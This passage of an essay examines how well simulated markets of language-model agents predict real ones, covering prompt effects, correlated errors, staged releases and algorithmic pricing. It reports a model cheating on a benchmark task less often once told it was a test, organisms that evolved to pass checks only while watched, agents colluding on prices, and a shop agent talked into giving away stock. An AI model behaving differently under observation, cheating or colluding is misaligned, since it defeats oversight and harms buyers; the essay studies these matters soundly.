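| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 |
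| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Chance also affected the results. Zhu and Chang took the four simulated buyers with the largest gains in the 14-billion-parameter model, 229 on average, and ran each three more times under both conditions. The average gain fell to 37.6. We'd expect a drop after picking the best results from a single round, since some of them were probably lucky.

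The sellers may not have been trying to make money in the way their instructions described. Sellers told to push harder for profit earned 33.8 on average, while those with ordinary self-interested instructions earned 57.5. This check covered only three buyers with two runs each, so it doesn't show that such instructions lower profits. Still, a prompt describing a "self-interested seller" doesn't guarantee that the model will act like one.

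To test the rules on sellers with known behaviour, Zhu and Chang replaced the language model with simple programs. When the program maximised profit, buyers gained 44.0 from the rules and sellers lost 68.5, a net loss of 24.5. When it forced wasteful extras on buyers, buyers again gained 44.0 but sellers lost only 25.3, a net gain of 18.7. So whether the rules help overall depends on how sellers behave, which the simulation had failed to establish. The language models were small and old by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may follow a profit instruction more reliably, but the mistake with the forms could happen with any model.

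New models can also overturn a result within days. The LessWrong user peralice had just published a finding that telling models about a test often doesn't stop them from cheating. Four days later, a new Claude model, Fable 5.2, behaved differently (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns one task that was easy to recognise as a trap.

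A result deserves more trust if it holds across model generations. For example, sellers run by GPT-4 and by the much later GPT-5.2 both charged more than the competitive price in the two-firm game, whereas cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma rose or fell sharply from one generation to the next.

### What simulated markets leave out

Earlier studies show that agents can deceive and bargain strategically, but *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) points out that these studies typically lack the feedback and enforcement of real marketplaces. Enforcement could remove the gain from collusion in the two-firm pricing game, where each firm earns about $11.50 more per period at the monopoly price than at the competitive one. If an authority had a 1% chance of catching the firms in any period, a fine of about $1,150 each would cancel that gain on average.

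That calculation works only if the agent, or its principal, takes the fine into account. In the metal auction, a warning about oversight made almost no difference once the chief executive was demanding profits. But the warning carried no fine, so it simulated the law poorly, and the result is weak evidence of how agents would behave if their principals had to pay.

Most simulations also keep the same mix of agents throughout, while real principals copy what makes money. Suppose 10% of sellers use aggressive instructions that earn 10% more than the others', and each group grows in proportion to its earnings. The ratio of aggressive to other sellers starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 a month. After two years it is

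1.1²⁴/9 ≈ 1.09

so slightly more than half of all sellers are aggressive. A simulation with 10% aggressive sellers would describe only the first month. In reality the advantage might shrink as aggressive sellers met each other more often, which is another thing a fixed population can't show.

Selection can produce agents that behave well only during tests, even if none of them reasons about being tested. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to eliminate organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they measured the rate of copying during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time. Something similar might happen in a marketplace that banned agents for failing an occasional honesty test, if the most profitable of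 the remaining agents spread.

People also adapt, so a simulation without them could make agent markets look either better or worse than they would be. *SidConArena* (2026), a study of agents in a bargaining game, lists as a limitation that it didn't test human players, who might learn to exploit the agents' biases. Journalists talked a shop's agent into giving away its stock, which suggests that this danger is real. But adaptation can also protect people, since a buyer whose agent overpaid once may check its next purchase or switch to another agent.

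Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, conclude from gaps like these that researchers need to move beyond simulations with fixed tasks, closed environments and narrow measures of success. They want simulations in which agents change their surroundings, take on new roles and invent new rules, while the surroundings change in turn. They think researchers should embrace unpredictability, and they expect such open-ended simulations to overtake static tests within a decade.

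But giving agents more freedom makes a simulation harder to check. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a more complex simulation may look more like real systems in general but be harder to adjust to any particular one. If simulated traders invent a currency and prices then double, it is hard to tell whether the currency caused the increase or whether real traders would ever do the same. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) asks researchers to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold.

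Chen and colleagues have a strong case about long-run claims, because a simulated market that can't change won't show how real markets develop over time. They go too far in calling static tests fundamentally inadequate, because testing a causal claim requires holding all but one factor constant. Their position paper also doesn't show that open-ended simulations predict real events better than static tests do.

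### A thousand agents on one model

A simulation with 1,000 agents is effectively a smaller sample than it sounds if they all run on the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 buyers' agents each read an advertisement for a used car, each has a 20% chance of falling for a false claim in it, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.1. That correlation is fairly weak. If one agent falls for the claim, the chance that another does rises from 20% to 28%.

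If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error of n agents has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

The average of m independent agents would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the 1,000 buyers' agents, this is

1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10

Adding more agents hardly helps. A hundred agents are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a million would be equivalent to only about ten, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ.

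If the agents' errors were independent, the share fooled by an advertisement would usually stay within about 1.3 percentage points of 20%. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors, the typical deviation would be about 12.7 points, so some advertisements might fool hardly anyone and others 40% of buyers. An experimenter who ran the market with one advertisement and treated the 1,000 agents as independent would report a figure that looked precise but could easily be wrong by half.

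The correlation between agents is a statistical nuisance, but it could also exist in deployment. If most buyers in a real market use the same model, a lie that works on one will probably work on many, and a dishonest seller only has to find it once. An experimenter who made the simulated agents artificially different would hide this danger.

Real markets may have more variety than a simulation with one model. Suppose the 1,000 buyers divide equally among four models, with a correlation of 0.1 between agents on the same model and none between models. Each group of 250 is worth

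250/(1 + 249 × 0.1) ≈ 9.7

independent agents, so all four are worth about 39, and the typical deviation falls from 12.7 points to 6.4. A simulation with one model would then overstate the swings by a factor of two. The true factor is probably smaller, since developers train their models on much of the same text and their errors are unlikely to be completely unrelated.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, so experimenters should measure the correlation for the errors they care about before deciding how to spend their budget. To learn how often one model is misled by false claims, they should test it on many different advertisements instead of adding buyers. To learn about AI agents in general, they need to test several models, because testing one model on more advertisements will not average out a weakness that all its copies share.

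### Checks that raise confidence

The most convincing check is to predict something before seeing it. A researcher could adjust a simulated market until it matches the first half of a real market's records, then predict the second half. The prediction should cover more than an average. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that agreement in the totals doesn't show that the individual decisions are right. For example, GPT-5.4's traders averaged exactly the competitive price in their first round but missed more than half of the possible gains. Checking the number of trades and each side's profit would have exposed the problem.

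Researchers can test a causal claim by repeating the comparison with a different story, different wording and a different mix of models. If disclosing limits reduces efficiency among both bicycle sellers and electricity traders, in self-play and in cross-play, the effect probably doesn't come from one phrase in a prompt or one model's habits. If the results disagree, as they did when the shared lake became a shared house, researchers have to limit any claim to the descriptions under which it held.

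A human baseline is useful when experimenters want agents to stand in for people, or want to know whether agents do better than the people they replace. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People often turn down low offers, although a purely selfish player would accept anything above zero. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that language models also reject low offers, but that how closely they match people varies with the model and prompt. So if one model matches people under one prompt, that is only weak evidence that another model or prompt will give the same result. If the question is how agents themselves will behave, a difference from people isn't an error.

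Replays start from real cases, as Anthropic's reruns of its book exchange did, so they are more likely to contain the right mix of situations. OpenAI argues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that simulated deployment is significantly better than traditional tests at finding new kinds of misbehaviour and estimating how often they will occur. But replaying a negotiation is harder than replaying a single request. If the new agent offers $45 where the old one offered $55, the seller's recorded reply no longer makes sense, and another model has to write a new one. After a few messages, most of the conversation may be simulated.

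Finally, a company can release agents to a few real users first and compare the results with the simulation's prediction before adding more. This brings in real money and real people, but a small release can miss rare events. If one sale in 10,000 ends in serious fraud, the chance of seeing no such fraud in 1,000 independent sales is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Small releases also miss problems that arise when many agents are in use at once. The first few applicants with job-hunting agents did well, and employers had trouble only once every applicant had one. A staged release therefore has to continue until the market is crowded with agents, with a way to remove them if the predictions start to fail.

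### Pricing algorithms in simulations and in the field

Automated pricing is one of the few areas where researchers can compare simulated sellers with real ones, and the broad pattern matches. Calvano's programs and Fish's language models settled on prices above the competitive level, and margins at German petrol stations rose where all the local rivals seemed to have adopted pricing software. The German stations also became quicker to follow a price cut, as Calvano's simulated sellers did.

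The margin increases also look similar in size, but this is limited evidence because anyone could get a close match by choosing the prompt. In the two-firm game, a seller with a $1 cost has a margin of 47 cents at the competitive price. GPT-4 charged $1.69 on average, for a margin of 69 cents, which is 47% higher. The estimated rise in Germany was about 38%. But GPT-5.2, given a different instruction, charged $1.79, for a margin 68% above the competitive one.

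The simulated figure also depends on an invented demand curve. It would be fairer to compare how far prices moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. GPT-4's prices moved about half of that distance, but researchers can't calculate the same figure for the stations because nobody has a reliable monopoly price for German petrol. The stations' margins rose only after about a year, which fits a slow learning process, but researchers can't compare the timing either, because a period in the two-firm game has no fixed length.

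The match between the simulations and the German petrol stations is weakest on mechanism. Researchers know what software their simulated sellers use, but they don't know whether rival stations shared a pricing program. If they did, a simulation that gives every firm its own independent program would leave out the cause. It would also leave out the effect of the bidding software that Australian batteries share.

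The field data thus support the claim that pricing software can raise prices without an agreement between people, and give some support to the claim that widespread adoption raises them. They don't validate any simulated figure for how often prices will rise, by how much, or where they will settle. The German software also didn't run on a language model, so the match between simulation and field data may not extend to sellers that use one.

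Germany's new rule that petrol stations may raise prices only once a day allows a stricter test. Researchers could build a simulated petrol market from prices before the rule, run it with several kinds of pricing software, and publish the margins they expect under the rule before looking at the new prices. Oil prices and demand will also have changed, so the simulation would need the actual figures for both. If only one kind of software correctly predicted the new margins and how quickly stations followed each other's price cuts, that would be much better evidence about what the real programs do than another simulation that ends in high prices.
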